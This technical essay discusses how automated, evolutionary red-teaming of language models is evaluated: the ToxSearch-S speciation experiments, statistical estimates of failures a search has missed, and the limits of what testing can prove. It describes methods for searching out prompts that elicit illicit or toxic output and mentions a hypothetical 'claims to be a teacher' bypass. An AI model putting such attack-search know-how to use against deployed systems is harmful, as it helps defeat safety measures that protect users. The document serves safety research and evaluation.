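In November, Shelar and Desell tested whether the results depend on how ToxSearch-S forms its species. They compared two similarity measures and two grouping methods, using OpenAI's moderation score for illicit content instead of toxicity.

The first measure is the distance between prompt embeddings. The second uses a model trained to judge entailment, which is whether one sentence implies another. Two prompts are close on the second measure only if the model predicts that each implies the other.

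One grouping method uses leaders, as in the original system. The other links any two prompts within the radius of each other and puts all prompts connected by a chain of links into one species. Suppose four prompts lie on a line at 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24, and the radius is 0.10. If the prompt at 0.08 is the leader, its species includes the prompts at 0 and 0.16 but not the one at 0.24. Chain grouping puts all four together because each is within 0.10 of the next, even though the ends are 0.24 apart. To extend a chain, a prompt needed at least four others within the radius with entailment, but only one with embeddings.

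These choices gave four versions with species. A fifth version had no species and chose parents from the best prompts overall. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, and a run with species took 18 to 22 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The main measure was the average fitness of the 50 best prompts in a run. The effective number of species in the table is lower than the plain count when some species are much larger than others.

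| Similarity and grouping | Median fitness of the top 50 | Median number of species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts | Effective number of species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leaders | 0.69 | 89 | 4% | 65.7 |
| Embedding, chains | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% | 22.1 |
| Entailment, leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% | 43.2 |
| Entailment, chains | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% | 1.0 |
| No species | 0.60 | – | – | – |

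Chain grouping had the higher median with both measures of similarity, but the advantage may be due to chance. Shelar and Desell estimate it at 0.050 with embeddings (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with entailment (−0.004 to 0.315). They report intervals only for the comparison between chain and leader grouping, so it is also uncertain whether any version with species really beat the one without.

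The advantage of chains, if real, may not come from how the prompts were grouped. The version with entailment and chains put nearly all its grouped prompts in one species, and all of them in four of the ten runs. When there is only one species, choosing parents within a species hardly restricts the search, yet this version tied for the highest fitness.

One possible explanation is that the two chain versions keep every prompt they have tested. By the end of a run, the leader versions had moved 17% and 21% of their prompts into an archive, where they could no longer become parents. Another is that much of the search's progress came from the ungrouped prompts. The search treats them as one more group when it chooses parents, so in a population with only one or two species, they supply a large share of the parents. If the dominant species froze, they could supply nearly all the parents. Shelar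 and Desell acknowledge that the experiment compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping method.

### Did species prevent convergence?

The variety of the 50 best prompts fell in all five versions, and neither grouping method reliably slowed the decline. With embeddings, the estimated difference in average distance favoured chains over leaders by 0.049. With entailment, it favoured leaders by 0.023. The intervals for both estimates included zero.

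Some decline was inevitable, however. After the first 50 evaluations, the "top 50" were the 50 starting prompts, which covered many topics. The group became more alike as the search replaced them with higher-scoring offspring, some of which shared parents. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that convergence was premature. Showing that would require evidence that the search neglected other productive regions.

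Tava's measurements of a single attacking model avoid this problem because they compare attacks written for the same harmful request before and after training, so a loss of variety can't come from dropping difficult topics. In each of the three runs, variety fell for 22 to 24 of the 25 requests, so a few unusual requests don't explain the result. All three runs used the same requests, so it is less clear how far the result applies to others.

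In the November experiment, the version with entailment and chains showed the strongest sign of convergence. Across its runs, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to one starting prompt about attacking databases. When Shelar and Desell inspected one run, they found reworded versions of that prompt and of another about phishing. GPTFuzzer's upper-confidence rule similarly concentrated its search on a few lineages.

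The version with embeddings and chains produced much more varied results. It had 21 species whose best prompt scored above 0.9, and they carried 20 different topic labels. Its fitness was no lower than that of the more concentrated version. This is the best evidence in the experiment that speciation can maintain several topics at high fitness.

But the 21 species appear to be a total over all ten runs, because a typical run had only three whose best prompt scored 0.8 or more. Each run probably reached a few topics, and different runs reached different ones, so part of the variety may come from repeating the search. Ten runs without species might also have covered many topics, but the published topic counts don't include that version. The two chain versions are also hard to compare on this measure, because a species counts once no matter how many topics it contains, while every ungrouped prompt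 counts separately.

### Why the number of species means little

The number of species depends heavily on the grouping scheme. Before the main runs, Shelar and Desell applied all four schemes to the same archive of 3,139 prompts. Grouping by leaders produced 356 species with embeddings and 463 with entailment, while grouping by chains produced 167 and 10. Because the prompts were the same each time, the different counts don't reflect differences in diversity.

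The radius causes the same difficulty as it does in fitness sharing. The next table shows how chain grouping with embeddings divided that archive at different radii.

| Radius | Number of species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 237 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 167 | 14% |
| 0.15 | 83 | 54% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 96% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 100% |

Between 0.10 and 0.20, the archive changes from many separate groups to one dominant group. Shelar and Desell used 0.10 in the main experiment. They could choose a sensible value because they already had thousands of prompts from earlier runs, but a team testing a new target would have to guess or use part of its budget for calibration.

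The number of species can also depend on how the computer schedules the work. In the June experiment, the same search ended with a median of 19 species on one process and 40 on four worker processes. The number of evaluations was the same, and the highest toxicity did not reliably change. The paper attributes the extra species to the order in which the system merged the workers' results into the population.

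The version with embeddings and leaders had the most species in November, with 89, but its best prompts were not consistently more varied than those of versions with fewer species. Many species can be in low-scoring regions or differ only slightly from one another, while one very large species can contain many topics. In the archive test with entailment and chains, 81% of grouped prompts were off-topic for their species, compared with under 2% for embeddings and chains.

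### Similar wording and similar failures

All four November versions group prompts by their text, but a red team needs to know whether the target's failures differ. Prompts with similar wording can lead to different failures. For example, "How can I stop someone reading my messages?" and "How can I read someone's messages?" share most of their words, but only the second could show that the target is willing to help with spying. Even with a single prompt, the target can leak private data in one response and produce an insult in the next.

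Different wording can also hide a shared failure. Suppose a target ignores its rules whenever a request claims to come from a teacher. A search might find this with prompts about drugs, fraud and weapons, and put them in three species with three topic labels, but the developers would have only one weakness to repair. The 20 topic labels in the November experiment don't identify shared failures, because they describe what the prompts asked about and not how the target failed. Shelar and Desell say that the labels are not a measure of behavioural diversity. The labels also come from the starting prompts, so the count can't be used to tell how many topics the search might have missed.

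Testing for entailment was a reasonable way to try to compare texts by meaning rather than wording. However, the entailment model was trained on pairs of statements, and questions and instructions don't imply one another in any obvious way, which may be why it connected so many unrelated prompts.

The June version tried to include the target's behaviour in the distance between two prompts. It gave 70% of the weight to the distance between their embeddings and 30% to the difference between the two responses' scores on eight Perspective attributes. But among the 100 starting prompts, the median distance was 0.434 for embeddings and 0.022 for responses, so the responses contributed almost nothing. Giving them more weight mainly made all the distances smaller, so more pairs fell within the fixed radius. The starting prompts formed no species when the responses had no weight, seven at 30% and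 ten at 40%. Most of that increase probably came from the smaller distances rather than from newly discovered differences in behaviour.

Moderation scores also record little about how a response fails. False medical advice and a fabricated legal citation could both score near zero on every Perspective attribute if the model wrote them politely. Labels for the kind of failure might be a better descriptor, but the search would then need the list of categories that speciation was supposed to replace.

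### Limits of the evidence

All the ToxSearch-S experiments used one small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, as both the prompt writer and the target, so the two share the same training. A different prompt writer might have explored other topics or reached a different level of fitness. In the original ToxSearch study, toxicity fell by roughly half when Shelar and Desell tried successful prompts on most other models, so the species that survive a search against one target may not correspond to weaknesses in another.

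A moderation score is also only a rough measure of failure. The median of 0.80 in November is an average classifier score for the best prompts, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The classifier rates how much a response resembles illicit content, not whether the information is correct or would help anyone cause harm. No independent judge confirmed the results. June's scores measure toxicity instead, so the two experiments' fitness values are not comparable.

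The search also scored only one response to each prompt. Picking the 50 highest scores from 2,000 tests favours prompts that drew an unusually bad response by chance, so the average score of those 50 would probably fall if Shelar and Desell tested them again. They list repeated sampling, several targets and independent safety judgments among the next steps. They also propose comparing leaders and chains under the same rules for keeping prompts and choosing parents, which would show whether the grouping itself matters. All ten November runs of each version started from the same 50 prompts, so even the wide intervals leave out uncertainty from the choice of seeds.

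## Software testing as species discovery: what a search can say about what it missed

ToxSearch-S uses species, defined by the wording of prompts, to keep its population varied. Software testers have also borrowed the idea of species from biology, but they use it to estimate how much they have not yet found. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest for a week will miss many species, but the catch gives a clue to how many. There are probably few left to find if nearly every species in the nets turned up dozens of times, and many more if most turned up only once.

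*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to fuzzing. Each input a fuzzer generates is like a captured insect, and its species is the behaviour it causes, such as the path it takes through the program. A species seen exactly once is a singleton.

In one example, the fuzzer AFL ran for 12 hours on a library for reading images. It generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths but no crashes. Of those paths, 447 were singletons. Dividing 447 by the number of inputs estimates the chance that the next input takes a new path, which is about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, there were 95 singletons in 124.8 million inputs, so the estimate had fallen below 1 in a million. A first crash would also count as a new species, so its chance can't be higher than the chance of a new species.

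The estimate covers only the inputs that AFL could generate by applying its own kinds of mutation to its starting files, so it excludes any crash that needs a different sort of file.

Estimating how many species remain is harder. After 12 hours, a formula based on how many species had been seen once and how many twice gave a total of about 6,370 paths, of which AFL had found 78%. After a week, the same formula gave 5,408, which would mean AFL had already found about 91% at 12 hours. The missing mass, the probability that the next test shows something new, doesn't depend on this total. A missing mass of 2% could be one kind of failure with a probability of 2% or 2,000 kinds with 0.001% each.

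### The Good-Turing estimate

The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

estimated missing mass = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

This works because any given test, had it come last, would have been a discovery only if no other test had shown the same kind of behaviour, making its kind a singleton. The share of tests that would have been discoveries if they had come last is therefore the number of singletons divided by the number of tests.

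A kind with probability p is still unseen after n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected estimate. The two contributions differ by a factor of 1 − p. Summed over all kinds, the estimate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n on average, however many kinds there are and however common each is.

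To estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next test reveals a new kind of failure, a red team would divide the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once (the singletons) by the total number of tests, including those the target passed. If 2,000 tests yield 40 singletons, the estimated missing mass is 2%, or about one test in 50.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular sample. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a limit that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no higher than:

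estimate + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 2,000 tests, the second term is 2.414 × √(4.382 / 2,000) = 0.113, or about 11 percentage points. The true missing mass could therefore be as high as 13%, and the matching lower limit is zero. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 255,000 tests.

The margin is wide because it has to cover every possible distribution. The typical error is much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that for large samples the root-mean-square error is at most about √(0.62 / n), which is 1.8 percentage points for 2,000 tests. If 15 kinds of failure had appeared exactly twice in this example, the paper's formula would give an error of about 0.4 percentage points. The 2% estimate is probably close to the truth, but a team that needs a guarantee has to use the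 wider margin.

A small absolute error can be a large relative one. If the estimate is one in a million and the truth is one in 10,000, the error is only 0.01 percentage points, but failures will be 100 times as common as expected. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee good relative accuracy for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

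A kind of failure seen only once is also poorly understood. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to kinds that have appeared fewer times than a chosen minimum. In the example with 15 kinds seen twice, the next test has about a 3.5% chance (40/2,000 + 2 × 15/2,000) of showing a kind seen at most once so far.

### When no test fails

If no test fails, there are no singletons and the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is far too reassuring. The rule of three is more useful. If the target fails on a share p of independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

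No failures in 3,000 tests gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If people then use the model a billion times, it could fail as many as a million times within that limit, or not at all, and the tests can't tell us which. Lowering the limit to one expected failure per billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a failure. EvoFlint's 0% for Claude on chemical and biological risks came from only 19 behaviours.

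### How evolutionary search breaks the assumptions

Both calculations assume that each test is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. To apply the results to real use, a team must also assume that users draw from the same distribution, that the judge is right and that everyone agrees on what counts as a kind of failure. Evolutionary red teaming violates or strains all of these assumptions.

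Tests in an evolutionary search are not independent, because offspring resemble their parents and tend to cause the same failures. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when each draw tends to repeat the previous one, the error in the Good-Turing estimate may not shrink as the sample grows. In an extreme case, a search might test every prompt alongside a near-copy that gets the same result. Every kind of failure it found would then appear at least twice, so the estimate would be zero however many kinds it had missed.

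Inherited credit increases the dependence between tests because it sends the search back to the relatives of successful prompts. Suppose the search in the earlier example next tries one variant of 30 of the 40 prompts that each found a singleton, and every variant causes the same failure as its parent. There are now 10 singletons in 2,030 tests, so the estimate falls from 2% to about 0.5%, although the new tests provide no information about the kinds of failure still missing.

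Related tests also weaken the rule of three. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses an effective sample size to discount attacks that share most of their components. If prompts come in unrelated families of m members, and any two in a family have similarity r, the effective sample size for n tests is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). With 30 families of 100 prompts and a similarity of 0.5, 3,000 tests count as only 59. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 5%. This is a rough illustration, because shared components don't measure exactly how closely the results are related.

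**The search changes its own distribution.** By design, each success changes which prompts the search writes next. One new stepping stone can open up a region that earlier tests gave no reason to expect. In Böhme's example, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes. A forecast from that data put the figure at 71.7% after 15 minutes, but it was actually 83.3%.

**Users and attackers draw prompts from different distributions than the search does.** If a failure occurs only in Welsh and the search writes only in English, the search will never find it, though Welsh speakers may encounter it often. Attackers differ even more, because they look for prompts that work and then reuse them. A prompt that an ordinary user would write once in a billion requests can become common after someone posts it online. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes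 gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it can't. More tests from the same search reduce sampling error, but they can't show how often users and attackers will write prompts that the search doesn't.

**The judge makes mistakes.** If it wrongly flags 20 harmless responses in 2,000 tests and files each under a different kind of failure, half of the 40 singletons in the example are false. Missed failures are worse, because a judge that never detects fabricated legal citations will record none, however many tests are run.

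**The estimate depends on how testers choose to define a kind.** Suppose they merge the 40 singletons into 10 broader kinds with four failures each. The estimate drops from 2% to zero with no new tests. If they treat every failed prompt as a separate kind, every failure is a singleton. A team should therefore settle its definitions before it starts counting.

### Residual risk under adaptive fuzzing

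Fuzzing researchers have studied the first two problems in detail, because most modern fuzzers also learn from their results. Böhme found in a preliminary study that the simple estimates worked reasonably well for AFL, even though it adapts. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk for adaptive ones. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

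They call the cause adaptive bias. As the fuzzer adapts, its chance of finding a particular error rises, but the estimate also counts all the inputs from earlier in the campaign, when that chance was lower.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, compared three estimators made for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One was at least 100 times too low on every program, and typically about 2,600 times too low, an error that gives false reassurance. The other two make a separate estimate for each stored input and then combine them. They were typically about 70 and 33 times too high, which wastes computing time. They overestimate partly because an input that the fuzzer has not yet varied gets a default 50% chance of leading to a discovery.

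Lee and Böhme also consider tests that each reveal several new things. In their example, the 100th run of a program enters a long, unexplored branch and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing the singletons by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. So they count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3 in 100. Red teams that test AI agents could use the same correction, because an agent can fail in several ways during one long task.

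Forecasts of progress have improved too. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, corrects for the bias by simulating non-adaptive campaigns, which cut the error at least tenfold on four of five programs. These corrections may not work as well for prompts, because a fuzzer may run millions of inputs and record exactly which code they reach, while a red-teaming search may have 2,000 prompts and an unreliable judge.

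### Sampling users instead of inputs

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to defect reports from a trial release, treating each report as a random draw from the user population. It estimates the chance that a user will encounter an unreported defect by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. Unlike a fuzzer's estimate, this gives more weight to defects that affect more users.

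The upper bound in the title holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports per sample, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true figure in only 53% of samples.

With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%, but in about 89% of the samples the reports already included every defect, so the true figure was zero and no estimate could be too low. Each defect accounted for 5% of encounters, while the average estimate was only about 0.6%. The estimate must therefore have been too low in nearly all of the other 11%, where at least one defect was missing.

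The method also needs independent records of each encounter with a defect, such as automatic crash reports, rather than a list with one entry per defect. That is a problem for language models, because users may not notice a false answer as they would a crash. The estimate applies only to the current version. Retraining a model to remove known failures changes its behaviour, so the team would need a new sample.

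### A separate random sample

The most direct fix is to separate finding failures from measuring them. The team first runs its search and freezes the archive of known failures. Then, without using the search, it draws a fresh random sample of tests from a stated source, such as real user requests, and counts how many show a kind of failure that isn't in the archive.

Because the archive is fixed, this is an ordinary proportion, so the Good-Turing estimate is unnecessary. If 40 of 2,000 fresh tests show a new kind of failure, the rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 2.7%. The general bound for the same figures had a margin of 11 percentage points. If none of 3,000 fresh tests shows a new kind, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%.

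The fresh tests are extra work, and most will probably find nothing. Requests from the same user may be related, so the sample should include only one request per user. The result applies only to the source of the sample, so it can't cover an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately.

A team can also sample from a distribution in which dangerous cases are more common, then weight each sample to correct for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate the probability of rare harmful responses to a given request. For most requests in one benchmark, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

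*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes adapting a related correction from ecology, which gives more weight to observations that were less likely to enter the sample. In evolutionary red teaming, that likelihood is hard to calculate because many lineages could lead to the same prompt. Weighting also can't correct for prompts that the search could never produce.

### Allocating tests by missing mass

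Bubeck and colleagues use the Good-Turing estimate to decide where to look next. They were trying to find dangerous combinations of faults in a power grid, with several sources of suggestions and too little time to simulate them all. Their rule, Good-UCB, gives each source i a score and takes the next test from the source with the highest:

score = singletons found by i / tests from i + C × √(ln(4t) / tests from i)

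Here t is the number of the current test. A singleton is a dangerous case seen exactly once across all sources. The second term favors sources with few tests, as in GPTFuzzer's upper-confidence rule, and C sets its weight.

In the earlier example, one family of prompts had 45 successes of the same kind in 50 tests, and another had five successes, each of a different kind, in 50 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favors the first family, but Good-UCB picks the second because its missing-mass estimate is 5/50, or 10%, compared with 0/50 for the first, and the bonuses are equal. With the value of C used in the proof, however, each bonus is about 1.4, far larger than the 0.1 difference between the estimates. Good-UCB would therefore split its tests almost evenly between the families for a long time, so a red team would want a smaller C.

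Bubeck and colleagues prove that Good-UCB finds nearly as many dangerous cases as an ideal strategy that knows each source's true missing mass. The proof assumes that each source draws independently from a fixed distribution and that no two sources can find the same dangerous case. Good-UCB also performed well in simulations where sources could find the same case. An evolving family of prompts violates the fixed-distribution assumption because its offspring keep changing. A red team could come closer to meeting it by using several fixed prompt-writing models, each with unchanging instructions, as the sources.

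### Forecasting rare behaviour

Forecasts can extend the evidence from a sample to a larger number of uses. A prompt that gets a refusal nearly every time can still have a small chance of causing a failure, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call its elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Measuring this probability shows how close each prompt came to causing a failure, which a single pass-or-fail result can't show.

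They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. They assume that it keeps shrinking by the same factor for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For the riskiest 1 in 10,000, the exponent would be 2.25, a probability of about 0.6%. For the riskiest 1 in 100,000, it would be about 1.7, a probability of 2%. In practice, they fit this trend to the 10 highest values in the sample.

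Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. In a broader set of tests with different sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

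The forecasts assume that the sample and real use follow the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. The researchers generated their prompts independently from fixed instructions, so prompts from an evolutionary search could not serve as the sample. Someone also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can forecast how often a model will give instructions for making a known poison but can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure.

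### Can MAP-Elites guarantee a full grid?

MAP-Elites has mathematical guarantees, but they apply to much simpler problems than red teaming. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) consider candidates that are strings of n zeros and ones. The grid has n + 1 cells, one for each possible number of ones. Each mutation flips each digit independently with a probability proportional to 1/n. Bossek and Sudholt prove that the average time to fill the whole grid grows no faster than n² ln n, whatever the fitness function.

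The proof works one cell at a time. Suppose the search has filled the cell for i ones but not the cell for i − 1. It can fill the second cell by picking the elite with i ones as the parent and flipping exactly one of those ones to zero. The chance of picking that parent is at least 1/(n + 1), and the chance of a suitable mutation is roughly proportional to i/n, so the expected wait is at most proportional to n²/i. Adding the waits for every i gives n² × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows like n² ln n. The same argument applies to flipping zeros to ones to fill the cells with more ones. For strings of 99 digits, with one flip per mutation on average, the proof shows that the search needs fewer than 280,000 evaluations on average to fill all 100 cells.

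Larger cells can make the task harder. If each cell covers five consecutive counts, there are only 20 cells, but the value of the growth formula rises from about 45,000 to 1.5 billion, ignoring constant factors. Each cell keeps only its fittest string, which may be as far as possible from the next empty cell. The search then has to flip five suitable digits in one mutation.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good candidate in each cell. The middle cells contain an enormous number of strings, and finding the best one in a cell could take exponential time. Bossek and Sudholt add that some of their results for finding the best strings would fail if zero and one swapped meanings for certain digits.

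For prompts, the proof fails at several points:

- **Reaching the next cell:** A search can always change the number of ones by flipping a digit. Nobody knows the chance that a language model will turn a role-play prompt about fraud into a slang prompt about privacy, and for some cells the chance may be zero.
- **Identifying the cell:** A computer can count ones without error, but a judge can put a prompt in the wrong risk category.
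- **Finding a failure:** The theorem guarantees only that each cell contains a candidate. As the Rainbow Teaming grids showed, a filled cell may hold a prompt that the target refuses.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) analyses two kinds of problem, including one in which the search must cover a set of items using subsets with the smallest total weight. It proves that MAP-Elites finds good approximate solutions in a reasonable time, while a search that keeps only the fittest candidates can take exponentially long on some examples. This supports the idea that weak candidates can be stepping stones, but the proofs concern the best solution found rather than how much of the grid the search fills.

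### What different claims require

Red-teaming results can support claims of very different strength. The table runs roughly from the easiest to justify to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These failures exist. | Saved responses that people or an independent judge have confirmed | How often they occur |
| This prompt causes a failure about 10% of the time. | Many fresh responses to the same prompt | Other prompts |
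| The search tested every kind on this list, and these kinds failed. | A list fixed in advance, checked labels and the number of tests for each kind | Kinds that aren't on the list |
| More of the same search would find few new kinds. | Several independent runs and an estimate corrected for adaptive bias | Other seeds, prompt writers and methods |
| In use like this sample, at most 0.1% of requests cause a new kind of failure. | A frozen archive, 3,000 independent fresh tests with no new kind, and a judge with a known error rate | Different users and deliberate attackers |
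| This named behaviour will stay rare at a much larger scale. | Measured elicitation probabilities and forecasts checked against larger samples | Changes in use and behaviours nobody has named |
| Attackers with this budget are unlikely to succeed. | Repeated attempts by independent teams who adapt to the model's defences | Better methods and larger budgets |
| No other failures exist. | A complete definition of failure and a proof that covers every possible input | Whether the definition and the proof's assumptions match the real world |

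Testing can't establish the last claim for a language model, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that even several rounds of red teaming and retraining can't provide dependable safety guarantees, because attacks can exploit capabilities that the tests didn't uncover.

A proof would also need a precise definition of failure, which is hard to write for something like deception. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) separates proving a guarantee under stated assumptions from showing that people can rely on it in a real application. For example, a developer might prove that a filter blocks every response containing a listed phrase. That guarantee would hold for every prompt, but the model could still give the same harmful advice in other words.
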